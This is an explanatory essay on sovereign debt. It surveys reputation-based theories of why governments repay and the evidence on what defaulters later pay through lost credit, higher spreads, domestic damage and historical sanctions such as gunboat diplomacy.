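Kletzer and Wright report figures from Peter Lindert and Peter Morton that fit this account. Lindert and Morton followed 1,552 foreign bonds of ten governments, many of which defaulted. On average, the promised return on these bonds was about 2 percentage points a year higher than on government bonds in the lenders' own countries. Even after the defaults, their actual return was 0.42 points higher. Lenders had evidently charged enough to cover their losses, though they could have done so without regarding any particular default as excusable.

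In Grossman and Van Huyck's model, a government that repudiates its debt can never issue debt again, because lenders expect it to repudiate any new debt too. A rational government therefore never repudiates, and lenders allow it no more debt than it will want to service. This ceiling is more likely to restrict borrowing when the government is impatient, does not much mind risk or has poor investments. If lenders eventually forgave repudiation, this would affect the ceiling in the same way as greater impatience.

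Bulow and Rogoff's proof already covers loans whose repayments vary with events, so excusing bad luck does not by itself answer it. The proof does not apply to Grossman and Van Huyck's model because a defaulter there cannot buy insurance to match the loan, and its savings are too limited to smooth its consumption fully. Bulow and Rogoff thought that world markets could usually provide such insurance.

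The distinction between an excusable default and a broken promise is also hard to apply. Cole, Dow and English (1989), in *Resumption of Lending in a Reputational Model of Sovereign Debt*, raise this difficulty against a similar model, in which borrowers never choose to violate their implicit contract, so every default in the historical record would have to be excusable. If lenders and borrower disagree about how bad the year was, the theory gives no way to decide whether a borrower that broke the payment schedule also broke its promise.

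### What a default reveals about a government

In the models discussed so far, lenders know exactly what the borrower is like. If they refuse to lend after a default, they are following a rule about how to treat defaulters, and that rule could set almost any period of exclusion. Bulow and Rogoff saw this as a further weakness of reputation models, since each creditor has to know how long the others will wait. Cole and colleagues found it strange that lenders should treat a borrower differently because of past behavior that gave them no new information about it.

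In their own model, lenders do learn something from a default. Some governments are stable and others are likely to fall soon, and lenders cannot see which kind is in power. A government cares about the future only as long as it expects to be in office. If the underlying discount factor is 0.95, a stable government with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year has an effective discount factor of about 0.90, while an unstable one with a 70 per cent chance has one of about 0.67. The example country's government needed a factor of about 0.86 to repay under the threat of permanent exclusion, so the stable government would repay and the unstable one would default.

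A default then reveals an unstable government, but governments change, often without lenders noticing. Suppose that each year an unstable government has a 30 per cent chance of being replaced by a stable one, and a stable government has a 2 per cent chance of being replaced by an unstable one. Lenders then put the chance that the government is stable at 30 per cent one year after a default, 50 per cent after two years, 64 per cent after three and 84 per cent after six. If an unstable government would repay nothing and safe assets yield 5 per cent, lenders need to charge about 31 per cent interest in the fifth year and about 24 per cent in the sixth. If even a stable government would default rather than pay more than 25 per cent, nobody can lend profitably before the sixth year. The length of market exclusion now follows from how often governments change and how much interest lenders would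 have to charge.

A stable government that inherits a default can borrow again without waiting if it pays part of the old debt, which an unstable government would not think worthwhile. The payment shows lenders that the government is stable, so they can lend again in the next period. Cole and colleagues found that some kind of partial repayment accompanied the return to borrowing in almost every past default they examined. This fits the model, though creditors might also have demanded the money simply because they wanted it.

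Uncertainty about a government's patience is not enough to overturn Bulow and Rogoff's theorem, because their proof covers patient and impatient governments alike. Cole and colleagues avoid the theorem only because output in their model is perishable, so a government that defaults cannot save any of it.

In *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, Amador and Phelan (2021) go further by supposing that some governments cannot default at all, perhaps because their constitution or convictions rule it out. Others are opportunistic and can default when it suits them. The government switches between the two types over time, and lenders cannot see which type they face. But lenders expect a committed government to borrow in a particular way at any given level of debt and bond price, so an opportunistic government that borrowed differently would risk revealing its type.

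Here reputation has an exact meaning. It is the probability that lenders assign to the committed type, which they update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose they start at 50 per cent and think that an opportunist would default in any given year with a probability of 20 per cent. After one year without a default, the probability of commitment is

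**0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.56**

After five such years, the probability that the government is committed is 0.75, assuming for simplicity that its type has not changed. A lender that would lose everything in a default and could earn 5 per cent elsewhere has to charge about 17 per cent at the start, but only about 10 per cent after five years. If the government defaults, the probability drops to zero, because a committed government would never default. It recovers only as lenders come to think that the government's type may have changed.

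Good behaviour therefore lowers the cost of borrowing, as the traditional account of reputation predicts. But opportunistic governments can borrow only because lenders think they might be committed. If lenders became certain that no government was committed, Bulow and Rogoff's reasoning would apply again. Amador and Phelan assume that committed governments exist and do not explain why a government would keep paying when default would leave its people better off.

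In *Reputation and Partial Default* (Amador and Phelan 2023), an opportunistic government can also impose a partial loss, or haircut, on its bondholders. At levels of debt that both types of government could reach without defaulting, a bigger haircut leads to higher interest rates on later bonds. Lenders thus distinguish between small and large defaults, as in Grossman and Van Huyck's account, but in this model the size of the loss affects what they believe about the government.

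### Trust in other dealings

If a default shows that a government is opportunistic, that may matter even to people who have never lent the country money. *Reputation With Multiple Relationships* (Kehoe and Cole 1991) bases a second reply on this idea. It argues that reputation can support large debts when a government has several relationships that depend on trust and its partners are unsure what kind of government it is. Kletzer and Wright mention a 1992 version in which one possible kind of government values honesty for its own sake.

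Whether reputation can hold a government to its debts depends on how far that reputation extends. A default damages a partial reputation by changing what others expect of the government as a borrower, while a general reputation also affects what they expect of it as an ally or trading partner. In formal terms, a reputation is general when one hidden trait governs the government's conduct in both fields. Impatience might be such a trait, since a government that will not sacrifice anything for future credit may not sacrifice anything for a future alliance either. An ally would learn much less from a default caused by a dislike of foreign bankers.

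The example country gains 21 in present value if it defaults and then saves. Suppose it also has an ally whose help is worth 2 a year, and the ally would end the relationship if it stopped trusting the government. At 5 per cent interest, losing that help for ever, starting next year, costs 40 today. The country will repay if a default is certain to destroy the ally's trust. If that is only a possibility, its probability must be at least 52.5 per cent for the country to repay, because 52.5 per cent of 40 is 21. With a purely partial reputation, the probability is zero and the country defaults.

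The other relationship must also last. If the alliance had only ten years to run, the lost help would be worth about 15 today, too little to deter default on a debt of 21. A loan from another bank would not work either, because the country could also replace that with savings. Kehoe and Cole (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, therefore require a relationship outside debt with enduring benefits. An alliance might qualify, since savings cannot replace military help.

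Bulow and Rogoff had conceded that a state might repay a loan to avoid losses outside lending, and Kehoe and Cole (1996), in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships*, set out what this would require. The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The remaining question is how large those losses are, which depends on whether governments that see a state break a promise in one field infer that it is unreliable in another.

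| Reply | Assumption dropped | How reputation deters default | What must be true in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kehoe and Cole on institutions; Kletzer and Wright | Foreign bankers keep their promises to a defaulter | Banks keep its deposits, and rival lenders stay away until it settles with its original lender | No court protects its savings, it cannot store wealth cheaply at home, and lenders know who has cheated |
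| Hellwig and Lorenzoni | Future income has a finite value | Savings earn too little to replace the loans it loses | Interest rates stay at or below growth indefinitely, and lenders expect others to take over the debt |
| Grossman and Van Huyck | A defaulter can buy insurance that matches the loan | Lenders excuse shortfalls in bad times but stop lending after repudiation | Lenders can recognise bad times and agree on what they excuse |
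| Amador and Phelan | Every government will default if it gains by doing so | Default exposes an opportunist, which then loses the better terms that a good record brings | Some governments would repay even at a loss, and lenders cannot tell which |
| Kehoe and Cole on spillover | Default affects only lending | Partners in other fields stop trusting the government | The same trait governs its conduct in both fields, and the other relationship is valuable, lasting and hard to replace |

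## What have governments that defaulted paid in later borrowing?

Most theories of reputation assume that lenders refuse to lend to a defaulter, or at least charge it more. Until recently, economists estimated that a defaulting government typically could not get new foreign loans for three to seven years, a period called market exclusion. Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025), in *Beyond Market Exclusion*, found a median of nine months. They also found that more than half of a defaulter's lenders never return, and that new credit falls by about half.

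### Most defaulters can still borrow something

Countries that owe money to the World Bank must report their long-term public foreign debts to it, loan by loan. Graf von Luckner and Horn obtained these confidential records for 120 developing and emerging economies from 1970 to 2020. The records cover 50,778 loans and 4,103 bonds owed to private foreign lenders. Each loan record names the lender. After merging different spellings and branches of the same bank, Graf von Luckner and Horn could follow 1,886 lenders over time.

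One study measured how long governments took to borrow again after they missed a payment or announced that they would restructure their debt. It counted a government as borrowing again when its debt to any one private foreign lender rose. Within a year, 61 per cent of defaulters had borrowed again. More than three-quarters did so before they had settled with the lenders they had failed to pay.

Earlier researchers found longer periods of exclusion for two reasons. Many assumed that a government in default could not borrow, so they counted all the time before a settlement as exclusion. They also usually counted a country as borrowing again only when its total debt to private foreign lenders rose. By that test, a government that repaid 50 to its old lenders and borrowed 30 from new ones would appear to be shut out, because its total debt fell by 20. When Graf von Luckner and Horn applied this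 older test to the same defaults, the median period was three to four times as long.

Ecuador defaulted in 1999, and in 2003 and 2004 it took out loans of close to 100 million dollars from groups of banks led by Deutsche Bank and BBVA. Earlier studies treated 2005 as the year it returned to the market. Its total debt to private foreign lenders had fallen every year from the default until then.

A new loan is not always a sign of trust. In the 1980s, large banks lent Mexico and Argentina enough to cover the interest falling due because they feared that the two countries would otherwise stop paying altogether. Graf von Luckner and Horn therefore tried stricter tests. The median wait is 12 months if new lending counts only once it doubles the country's debt to a single lender, and 14 months if it counts only when it comes from a lender to whom the country owes nothing.

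Even nine months may overstate the effect of default, since a government may go that long without a loan because it does not need one. Graf von Luckner and Horn picked arbitrary dates two to ten years before the same governments defaulted and measured how long they took to borrow next. The waits were almost the same as after default. Some defaulters waited much longer. Madagascar got no new private foreign loan for 21 years after its default in 1987, and Togo got none for almost 24 years after 1991. The longest waits were mostly in very poor countries or in countries going through war or political collapse, and lenders had typically lost most of their money there.

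### Half the lenders never come back

A country that can borrow again may still be cut off from many of its former lenders. Within about five years of a default, a country has lost around 30 lenders, half of those it had. Graf von Luckner and Horn count the bond market as a single lender. It stays closed to defaulters for much longer than banks do, and more than half of defaulters issue no international bond in the following ten years.

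The lenders that remain after a default tend to specialise in risky countries. Graf von Luckner and Horn ranked lenders by the credit ratings of the other governments they lent to. Over the ten years after a default, the average rank of a country's lenders falls by about 20 places on a scale of 100. Brazil defaulted in 1982 and did not regain its earlier standing with lenders until the early 2000s.

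Measuring the fall in new credit requires a fair comparison. In the raw data, countries borrow more after a default than other countries do, because only a country that has borrowed can default. The strictest comparison therefore takes one bank at a time and compares the change in its lending to the defaulter with the change in its lending to other countries over the same years. The resulting estimate is −0.748 on a natural logarithmic scale, which means the bank lends 53 per cent less to the defaulter than it otherwise would have (e^−0.748 ≈ 0.47).

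This average combines a slow decline with a slower recovery. New credit is about 30 per cent lower in the year of the default and more than 80 per cent lower by the fourth year. The banks that kept lending then begin to return to their old amounts, but after ten years the country's total borrowing is still about 75 per cent below its earlier level, apparently because few new lenders replace those that left. Some of this shortfall may have other causes. If banks withdraw from emerging markets in general after a wave of defaults, a defaulter's total borrowing will fall even if nobody distrusts it in particular.

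Comparing each bank with itself rules out that the bank had less money to lend, but the country could still have become a worse risk for reasons unrelated to whether it keeps its promises. Lending to defaulters was not falling relative to lending to other countries before the default, so a long decline is an unlikely explanation. But a sudden recession or a change of government could cause both the default and the loss of credit, and Graf von Luckner and Horn acknowledge that their method cannot exclude this.

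The bond market may also have closed for reasons other than distrust. Many bond funds have rules against buying low-rated debt, and creditors who are suing a government may try to seize the proceeds of a new bond. In 1827, after Spain had tried to list a new bond in London while in default on earlier ones, the committee of the London Stock Exchange refused to recognise trades in new bonds of any government that had not paid what it owed on old loans. This older case looks more like punishment, since the rule also stopped investors who would gladly have lent.

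### What short exclusion does to the theory

Nine months without credit would not deter the example country, whose income is 80 in bad years and 120 in good ones. If it defaults in a good year, it does not need another loan until the following year, when the exclusion is over, so it keeps the 21 it owed and loses nothing.

Suppose that the default permanently halves the government's credit, so that it can borrow only 10 in each bad year instead of 20. After the year of the default, it consumes 90 in bad years and 109.5 in good ones. On the logarithmic measure, with a discount factor of 0.95, the present value of this loss is about 0.09, while the gain from keeping the 21 is 0.19, so the government would still default. The loss from losing all its credit would be 0.39, more than four times as large, because the first 10 units of borrowing help most in a bad year. These figures also depend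 on the country being unable to save. If it can save, Bulow and Rogoff's argument applies and the loss is smaller still.

Graf von Luckner and Horn ran a similar exercise with the economist Cristina Arellano's widely used 2008 model. In that model, a defaulter loses its credit and part of its income until lenders readmit it. They raised the chance of readmission in each period from 28 per cent to 99 per cent. The government could then carry debt only when output was above its trend, and very little even then, because readmission ended both penalties.

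This test is harsher than their own data justify. A period in Arellano's model is a quarter of a year, so a 28 per cent chance of regaining credit each period already implies an average exclusion of between ten and eleven months, and a 99 per cent chance implies about three. The result also depends on tying the loss of income to the loss of credit. Hatchondo and Martinez found that exclusion makes little difference in models where default reduces income directly.

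As an alternative, Graf von Luckner and Horn extend Amador and Phelan's model, in which lenders judge how likely a government is to repay. In their version, some lenders are choosier than others, and the choosier ones stop lending after a default. Borrowing heavily from the few that remain would quickly push up the interest rate, so the government borrows less. Total exclusion cannot happen in this model, because a government with no lenders would have nothing to default on. Lenders would then consider it perfectly safe, and all of them would want to lend.

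The model also explains why some countries default repeatedly. A government with a poor reputation and few lenders has less to lose from another default. But Graf von Luckner and Horn built the model to illustrate a mechanism and did not fit it to the data. Distrust could produce the pattern they found, but much of it could also come from a weak economy.

### How much more defaulters pay in interest

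Economists usually measure the interest penalty by the spread, the difference between the yield on a government's bonds and the yield on a safe bond. They express it in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. On a debt of 10 billion dollars, a spread of 100 basis points adds 100 million dollars a year in interest.

Borensztein and Panizza concluded in *The Costs of Sovereign Default* (2008) that the economic costs of default are significant but short-lived. Graf von Luckner and Horn cite the paper's estimate that spreads rise by 400 basis points immediately after a default, and that the effect is no longer statistically detectable within two years.

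Cruces and Trebesch (2011), in *Sovereign Defaults*, suspected that such results came from treating all defaults alike. A government that pays a few months late and one that wipes out most of its debt both count as defaulters. They therefore calculated the loss to creditors, or haircut, in 180 restructurings by 68 countries between 1970 and 2010:

**H = 1 − (present value of the new debt / present value of the old debt)**

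A haircut is the share of value that creditors lose when they exchange old bonds for new ones, with both valued at the same interest rate. The average haircut was 37 per cent, equivalent to exchanging old bonds worth 100 for new ones worth 63, but half of all haircuts were either below 23 per cent or above 53 per cent. In *Sovereign Haircuts*, Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues (2024) later extended the record back to 1815 and found an average of around 45 per cent.

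Cruces and Trebesch found, as Borensztein and Panizza had, that the effect on spreads disappeared after two years when they recorded only whether a country had restructured its debt. The effect lasted when they used the size of the haircut instead. A haircut larger by 22 percentage points went with spreads about 150 basis points higher in the first year after the settlement and 70 basis points higher in the fourth and fifth years. Countries that had imposed larger losses also took longer to return to the market, although Cruces and Trebesch measured this partly from countries' total debts, which makes exclusion look longer than it is.

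A government that imposes a large loss on investors may be in worse shape than one that imposes a small loss. Cruces and Trebesch adjusted for debt, growth, inflation, foreign reserves, credit ratings, political risk and permanent differences between countries. They warn that they may have missed some hidden weakness, and their results for spreads rest on only 27 restructurings. One reason to favour distrust as the explanation is that investors demanded more interest after larger losses, even though these left countries with less debt, which should have made them safer borrowers.

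Catão and Mano (2017), in *Default premium*, tried to isolate the part of the spread that comes from a country's credit history. They used bond yields from 1870 to 1938 and from 1970 to 2014, and first estimated how much of each spread the state of the economy could explain. They then added three measures of investors' memory:

- the share of past years that the country had spent in default
- the number of years since its last default
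- whether it was in the first, second, third, fourth or fifth year after a settlement

The default premium is the part of the spread that these three measures together account for. In the earlier period it averaged about 250 basis points when a country returned to the market and about 150 five years later. In the later period the corresponding figures were about 350 and about 200. The premium made up between 30 and 60 per cent of the spread in the first five years.

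Unlike Cruces and Trebesch, Catão and Mano found that the size of the haircut added almost nothing to what a country later paid to borrow. They explain that nearly 90 per cent of the variation in haircuts can be predicted from facts already in their calculation, such as how much the country owed and how long it stayed in default. The longer a country stayed in default, the more it paid to borrow afterwards. They allow that investors might still learn something new from an exceptionally large haircut.

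If lenders lose 45 per cent of their money in a default, an extra 3.5 percentage points of interest compensates them for an added default risk of about 8 per cent a year. This premium is a reputational penalty to the extent that lenders expect the added risk because of the government's past conduct.

But investors can learn about more than a government's honesty from its past conduct. A country that has defaulted may have a weak tax system or unstable politics, which growth rates and debt ratios don't fully capture. Catão and Mano show that investors use credit history in addition to published statistics, but they cannot show whether investors conclude from it that the government is unwilling to pay or that it is likely to be unable to.

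The increase is far smaller on new bank loans. Graf von Luckner and Horn found that three to five years after a default, a lender charged the same government only 30 to 40 basis points more. Part of the gap arises because the number of old bonds in circulation is fixed, so their price has to fall when investors want fewer of them, while a government looking for a new loan can respond to a high rate by borrowing less. The figure also leaves out fees, collateral, and loans that were too expensive for the two sides to agree on. A defaulter therefore loses mostly by getting less credit, and the rate on the loans it does get understates that loss.

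### Judging a default by its circumstances

All these averages mix defaults that surprised lenders with defaults they had expected. In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), the political scientist Michael Tomz argued that investors consider the circumstances and sort borrowers into three types. Stalwarts pay in good times and bad. Fair-weather borrowers pay in good times but default in bad ones. Lemons may default even when they could easily pay.

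Suppose lenders think a new borrower is equally likely to be any of the three types. Suppose also, for simplicity, that lemons always default. If the country pays during a boom, lenders can rule out the lemon but cannot tell a stalwart from a fair-weather borrower. If it pays during a slump, they know it is a stalwart. If it defaults during a slump, they can rule out only the stalwart. If it defaults during a boom, they know it is a lemon.

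A default can therefore badly damage one government's reputation without harming another's. Lenders expect a known fair-weather borrower to default in a slump and have already charged it for that risk. In Amador and Phelan's model, by contrast, any default proves that the government is opportunistic. Tomz's theory is closer to Grossman and Van Huyck's idea of excusable default, but it also allows for lenders learning what kind of borrower they have.

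If Tomz is right, an average over all defaults will understate the penalty for the inexcusable ones. *Rethinking sovereign default*, Gill's review of research on why states repay, cites a finding by Tomz and Mark Wright that a notable share of defaults occurred when economic conditions should have allowed payment. Inexcusable defaults are therefore common enough for the distinction to matter.

Ecuador's defaults in 1999 and 2008 allow a rough comparison. Graf von Luckner and Horn record that the country waited 19 months for new private credit after the first and 56 months after the second, which Gill describes as an outright repudiation. Tomz's theory predicts a longer wait after the second default, though that default came during a worldwide financial crisis, when credit was scarce for everybody.

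For the theory to work, investors must roughly agree on what a government could have afforded. Gill draws on historical work by Odette Lienau, who found that investors and institutions can react quite differently to the same default and doubts that markets respond as uniformly as Tomz supposes. Lenders may also care less about a borrower's type if someone else is likely to rescue it. Ferry and Shea (2025), in *Crises and Consequences*, argue that American support works like subsidised insurance for some governments, encouraging them to take more financial risks and making default more likely. They think this helps explain why punishment varies so much among defaulters.

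Governments watch what happens to others that default. In 1932, France defaulted on its war debts to the United States and suffered few financial consequences. According to Gill, this helped Britain decide to stop paying its own war debts.

### Damage at home

A government that defaults on foreigners usually hurts its own people too. Domestic banks often hold many government bonds, and when the bonds lose value, the banks have less capital and lend less to firms. Private credit falls more after a default in countries where banks hold more government bonds, and governments in those countries default less often.

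*Borrowing Constraints in Emerging Markets* (2022) compares Argentine banks by how exposed they were, before the country's 2001 default, to government debt and to a devaluation. The more exposed banks cut their lending more sharply after the government lifted its freeze on deposits in late 2002. But Argentina also gave up its fixed exchange rate during the crisis, so the default was not the only cause of these banks' losses.

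Estimates for whole economies are harder to interpret. In *No Pay, No Debt*, Manzano Quiroga (2025) used the synthetic control method, which compares a defaulter with a combination of non-defaulting countries that had followed a similar economic path before the default. The later gap between the two is an estimate of the default's effect. Manzano Quiroga found lasting losses in income per person, investment and trade in most cases, mixed results for unemployment and no clear effect on inflation.

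The losses often began before the default. Manzano Quiroga attributes this to people anticipating the default, but the same pattern would appear if a recession had caused it. Matching countries on their past cannot easily separate these two explanations, because the defaulter may have suffered a shock that the matched country did not.

Lasting losses can be consistent with Borensztein and Panizza's finding that the costs of default soon fade, because growth can recover without making up the lost output. An economy that normally grows by 3 per cent a year but shrinks by 2 per cent in the year of a default will be about 5 per cent smaller than it would have been, even if it grows by 3 per cent in every later year. Chamon and Roldán (2023) note in *Sovereign Debt Tolerance with Potentially Permanent Costs of Default* that most theory assumes output recovers once lenders return, whereas the evidence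 suggests that it may never get back to its earlier trend.

A default may hurt the poor in particular, because the agency that pays pensions and benefits often depends on the general government budget and may run short of money when the government does. *The Costs of Sovereign Debt Crises*, a summary published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes the social and economic costs as long-lasting. Some of this hardship, like some of the lost output, would have come with the recession even if the government had kept paying its creditors.

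Most of this damage is neither a reputational penalty nor a direct sanction. A bank whose government bonds have lost half their value must cut its lending even if it trusts the government and has no wish to punish it. Gill notes that a default can also frighten investors into withdrawing their money by exposing weaknesses in the economy or an ineffective government. This case is borderline because investors do change their beliefs, but mainly about the country's prospects and competence, and only partly about whether it keeps its word.

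Domestic damage can still deter default, even if it is short-lived, provided it is severe. The arithmetic of Bulow and Rogoff's second theorem is the same whether the loss of income comes from failing banks or hostile creditors. In the example country, a loss of 5 units a year for five years, beginning in the year of the default, is worth almost 23 today at 5 per cent interest, which is enough to support the debt of 21.

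Politicians also have a personal reason to avoid default, since they may lose their jobs. Borensztein and Panizza found that the political consequences of a debt crisis are particularly dire for incumbent governments and finance ministers, much as they are after a currency crisis. These consequences come quickly and fall on the people who make the decision, so they can deter even a minister who gives little thought to the country's credit ten years from now. But voters may be punishing politicians more for the recession than for the default. A minister who expects to be punished whether or not the government pays has less reason to keep paying.

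## What have direct sanctions achieved against governments that default?

Under Bulow and Rogoff's second theorem, a country can borrow up to the present value of the penalties its lenders can impose. In practice, lenders and defaulting governments usually negotiate. Bulow and Rogoff (1989) modeled these negotiations in *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* and found that lenders can expect to get the full value of the damage they could do if their threat is weak, but less than that if it is very powerful.

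### What a threat is worth in a bargain

Suppose a country exports copper worth 90 a year and has no use for copper at home. It owes more than it will ever repay, and its creditors can block every shipment until it reaches an agreement with them. If the creditors could make one final offer, they could demand almost all of the 90. But the country can refuse and make a counter-offer while the copper sits unsold. Delay hurts both sides, because each would rather have the money sooner.

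Bulow and Rogoff use a bargaining model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which the two sides take turns to make offers. Each accepts an offer that is at least as good as what it could get by waiting. When offers follow one another quickly, the two sides settle at the point where a short delay would cost them equal amounts. Let q be the creditors' share of the export revenue, r the interest rate they could earn elsewhere, δ the rate at which the country's leaders discount the future, and γ the share of the goods that spoils in storage each year. Then

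**q(γ + r) = (1 − q)(γ + δ), so q = (γ + δ)/(2γ + δ + r)**

Copper does not spoil, so γ is zero. If r is 5 per cent and δ is 10 per cent, the creditors get two-thirds of the revenue, or 60, and the country keeps 30. Delay then costs the creditors 5 per cent of 60 a year and the country 10 per cent of 30, which is 3 in both cases. If the country exported bananas, the fruit would rot during any delay, which would put both sides under similar pressure, and they would split the revenue more evenly.

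At 5 per cent interest, payments of 60 a year support a debt of 1,200. Payments equal to the full threatened loss of 90 a year would have supported 1,800. Being able to do more harm would not help these creditors. They would get the same 60 even if they could destroy only 70 of the 90.

When a threat is weak, by contrast, creditors collect its full value. Suppose they can only force the country to ship its copper by roundabout routes, which costs it 9 a year. The country will never pay them more than 9, because it can ship without an agreement and keep 81. But it cannot bargain them below 9 either, because holding the copper back would leave it with much less than 81. The creditors therefore collect 9 a year, which supports a debt of 180.

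Bulow and Rogoff assume that the country's leaders are less patient than the banks, which is why the leaders borrow. The creditors' bargaining share is therefore always more than half, and bargaining reduces what they get only if they could destroy more than half the value of the country's exports. Estimates of the damage creditors can do are far lower. Peruvian officials thought that getting round trade sanctions after a total default would cost 10 to 15 per cent of the value of their trade. In this model, then, bargaining does not reduce what creditors can get from a threat of realistic size, and lending is limited because the threat is small.

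Even the threat of a small disruption to trade might have been enough to keep governments paying their debts in the 1980s. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico together produced 433 billion dollars of output in 1984. Bulow and Rogoff calculated that disruption costing these countries 9 per cent of their trade, or just under 3 per cent of output, would hurt them more than paying creditors 5 per cent of the debt every year.

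The model also offers an unusual explanation of why defaults become more common when world interest rates rise. If r rises from 5 to 8 per cent, the copper exporter's creditors become more eager to take their money and invest it elsewhere, so they settle for 50 instead of 60. A government may then pay less because it has more bargaining power, even if it could still afford to pay as much as before.

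Creditors in this model never carry out their threats, because both sides do better with a deal. This makes the theory hard to test, since the absence of sanctions could mean either that the threat works or that nobody fears it. But the model also predicts immediate agreement, whereas real governments have stayed in default for years. Bulow and Rogoff suggest that hidden information could explain such delays.

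The threat of sanctions sometimes leads third parties to pay part of a government's debt. A breakdown in trade would also hurt the defaulter's trading partners, so the banks and the debtor can hold out until those partners' governments contribute. These governments might give more money to international lending agencies or tax breaks to the banks, in either case at the expense of taxpayers in the creditor countries.

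### Gunboats and foreign tax collectors

Creditors' governments have sometimes gone much further than obstructing trade. Mitchener and Weidenmier (2005), in *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment*, examined 43 defaults between 1870 and 1913. They found that 12 of them, or 28 per cent, led to "supersanctions", meaning military pressure or foreign control of the defaulter's public finances. After six other defaults, private creditors took over assets such as railways or public land. In the paper's 2010 version, the share of defaults followed by supersanctions is closer to one in three.

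The best-known use of military force against a defaulting government was in Venezuela. At the end of 1902, Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded its ports, and German ships shelled a fort. President Castro agreed to arbitration in February 1903. The tribunal at The Hague later allowed the three powers to collect ahead of creditor countries that had not joined the blockade, which rewarded them for using force.

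More often, foreigners took charge of the defaulter's revenues. From 1881, a council representing bondholders collected Ottoman taxes that the government had set aside for its debts. Britain took over Egypt's finances after occupying the country in 1882, and European powers began supervising Greece's in 1898. Supersanctions lasted about 11 years on average.

A 28 per cent chance of such treatment could deter a default if the treatment was harsh enough. The example country, with an average income of 100 a year, gains 21 by defaulting and then saving. The sanction would have to cost it at least 75 to offset that gain on average, because 28 per cent of 75 is 21. Losing control of the treasury for a decade might well be that large a loss for a government.

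Mitchener and Weidenmier found that countries subjected to supersanctions were in default for nearly 47 per cent of the period before the intervention and almost none of the time afterwards. The spread on these countries' bonds fell by about 800 basis points.

They also estimated the risk of default that investors saw in new bonds. If investors expect to lose everything in a default, the probability of default p that makes a risky bond as attractive as a safe one solves

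**R(1 − p) − 100p = safe return**

where R is the bond's promised return in per cent. For a bond that promises 8 per cent when safe British bonds pay 3, p is 5/108, or about 4.6 per cent a year. On average, this probability fell by 63 per cent after a supersanction. The estimate covers only five countries, because the others issued no new bonds in London before the First World War. In one of the five, Nicaragua, the estimated risk rose.

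Some of this improvement would probably have happened without any intervention. Spreads are very high while a country is in default and usually fall once it settles, no matter who brings about the settlement. Mitchener and Weidenmier compared the defaulters with Chile, which paid its debts throughout, but that corrects only for the general fall in interest rates. They acknowledge they cannot know what the defaulters would have done if left alone, though they doubt that countries with such records would have reformed.

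Besides punishing a debtor, foreign control could also repair its finances. In Egypt, British officials collected taxes more efficiently and limited spending, and within about ten years the debt fell from ten times the government's annual revenue to five times. Egypt could then borrow at about half its previous interest rate, since lenders had reason to trust the British administrators even if they didn't trust Egypt's own promises. The only countries that borrowed heavily after a supersanction were Egypt, Greece and Turkey, all of which had surrendered control of their finances for many years. These cases show that creditors get paid when they take the decision to repay away from the debtor, but are weaker evidence that the fear of losing control makes an independent government pay.

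Tomz rejects the idea that military threats or trade sanctions sustained the sovereign debt market. *(At Least) Four Theories for Sovereign Default* (Eberhardt 2021) reports that he searched tens of thousands of press cuttings from 1870 to 1914 and found almost no mention of sanctions. The cuttings were collected by the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders, an association of British creditors. Tomz also argues that foreign powers blockaded Venezuela because of injuries to foreigners and their property, not because of unpaid bonds. Investors lent to countries that the investors' own governments could not coerce, and debtors were no more likely to repay militarily strong creditor countries than weak ones.

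The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Mitchener and Weidenmier count interventions that came after a default, whatever caused them. By their own account, several had other causes as well. Britain moved into Egypt after Europeans were murdered there. Greece had lost a war to Turkey and owed an indemnity, and it accepted foreign control as part of the settlement. In Venezuela, a revolution had destroyed much foreign property. Mitchener and Weidenmier add that creditor governments mostly intervened where they had strategic or military interests. The House of Baring, the largest provider of trade credit at the time, asked the British government in the 1860s to make Guatemala pay, without success.

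A government's risk of intervention therefore depended heavily on its country's location. A government could default with little fear of intervention if no great power cared about the area, while a country beside an important canal might lose its independence for reasons unrelated to its debts. In both cases, default changed the risk by less than the figure of 28 per cent suggests.

The press cuttings have limits too, because diplomats can make threats in private. Bond prices offer other evidence. In 1904, President Theodore Roosevelt announced that the United States would police its southern neighbours and see that they paid their debts, a policy known as the Roosevelt Corollary. Mitchener and Weidenmier (2004), in *Empire, Public Goods, and the Roosevelt Corollary*, found that the price of debt issued by countries in the American sphere of influence rose by 74 per cent on average over the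 following year. Investors evidently expected the policy to help them. Part of the rise may have come from hopes of peace, since the policy also seems to have reduced conflict in the region, but Mitchener and Weidenmier attribute these countries' debt settlements mainly to gunboats and the threat of lost sovereignty.

A trade sanction supported a small amount of lending to the Confederacy during the American Civil War. After gun contractors stopped supplying it on credit because of unpaid bills, the Confederacy issued bonds in England, largely to settle those bills. It was still making payments on the bonds in March 1865, weeks before its capital fell. But the bonds covered less than 2 per cent of its spending. Weidenmier concludes in *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment* (2004) that larger loans would have required a reputation or some other sanction.

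### Why trade falls after a default

Creditors no longer send warships, so obstructing trade is the obvious modern form of the penalty Bulow and Rogoff had in mind. Mitchener and Weidenmier cite work by the economist Andrew Rose, who used data from the second half of the twentieth century. Rose found that trade between a defaulter and its creditor countries fell by about 8 per cent a year, and that the effect lasted at least 15 years. This seems to support Bulow and Rogoff, but Rose did not establish why trade fell.

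If creditor countries were punishing the defaulter, its trade with them should have fallen more than its trade with other countries. José Vicente Martinez and Guido Sandleris tested this with a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from their sizes, the distance between them and other features such as a common language. They estimated the effect of default on all of a country's trade and the additional effect on its trade with the creditors it had not paid.

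Martinez and Sandleris found that a defaulter's total trade fell by about 3.2 per cent a year for five years, almost 16 per cent altogether (Sandleris 2016, *The Costs of Sovereign Default: Theory and Empirical Evidence*). Trade with the unpaid creditors' countries did not fall significantly more than other trade, and most of the decline was in trade with countries that were not creditors. Martinez and Sandleris also checked whether all the main creditor countries, including those that had lost nothing, were punishing defaulters together, and found no sign of it.

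Open trade sanctions are just as hard to find. Over about thirty years, governments defaulted 116 times on private creditors and 269 times on official ones, but Sandleris finds it hard to name a single case in which a creditor country responded by openly imposing substantial trade restrictions.

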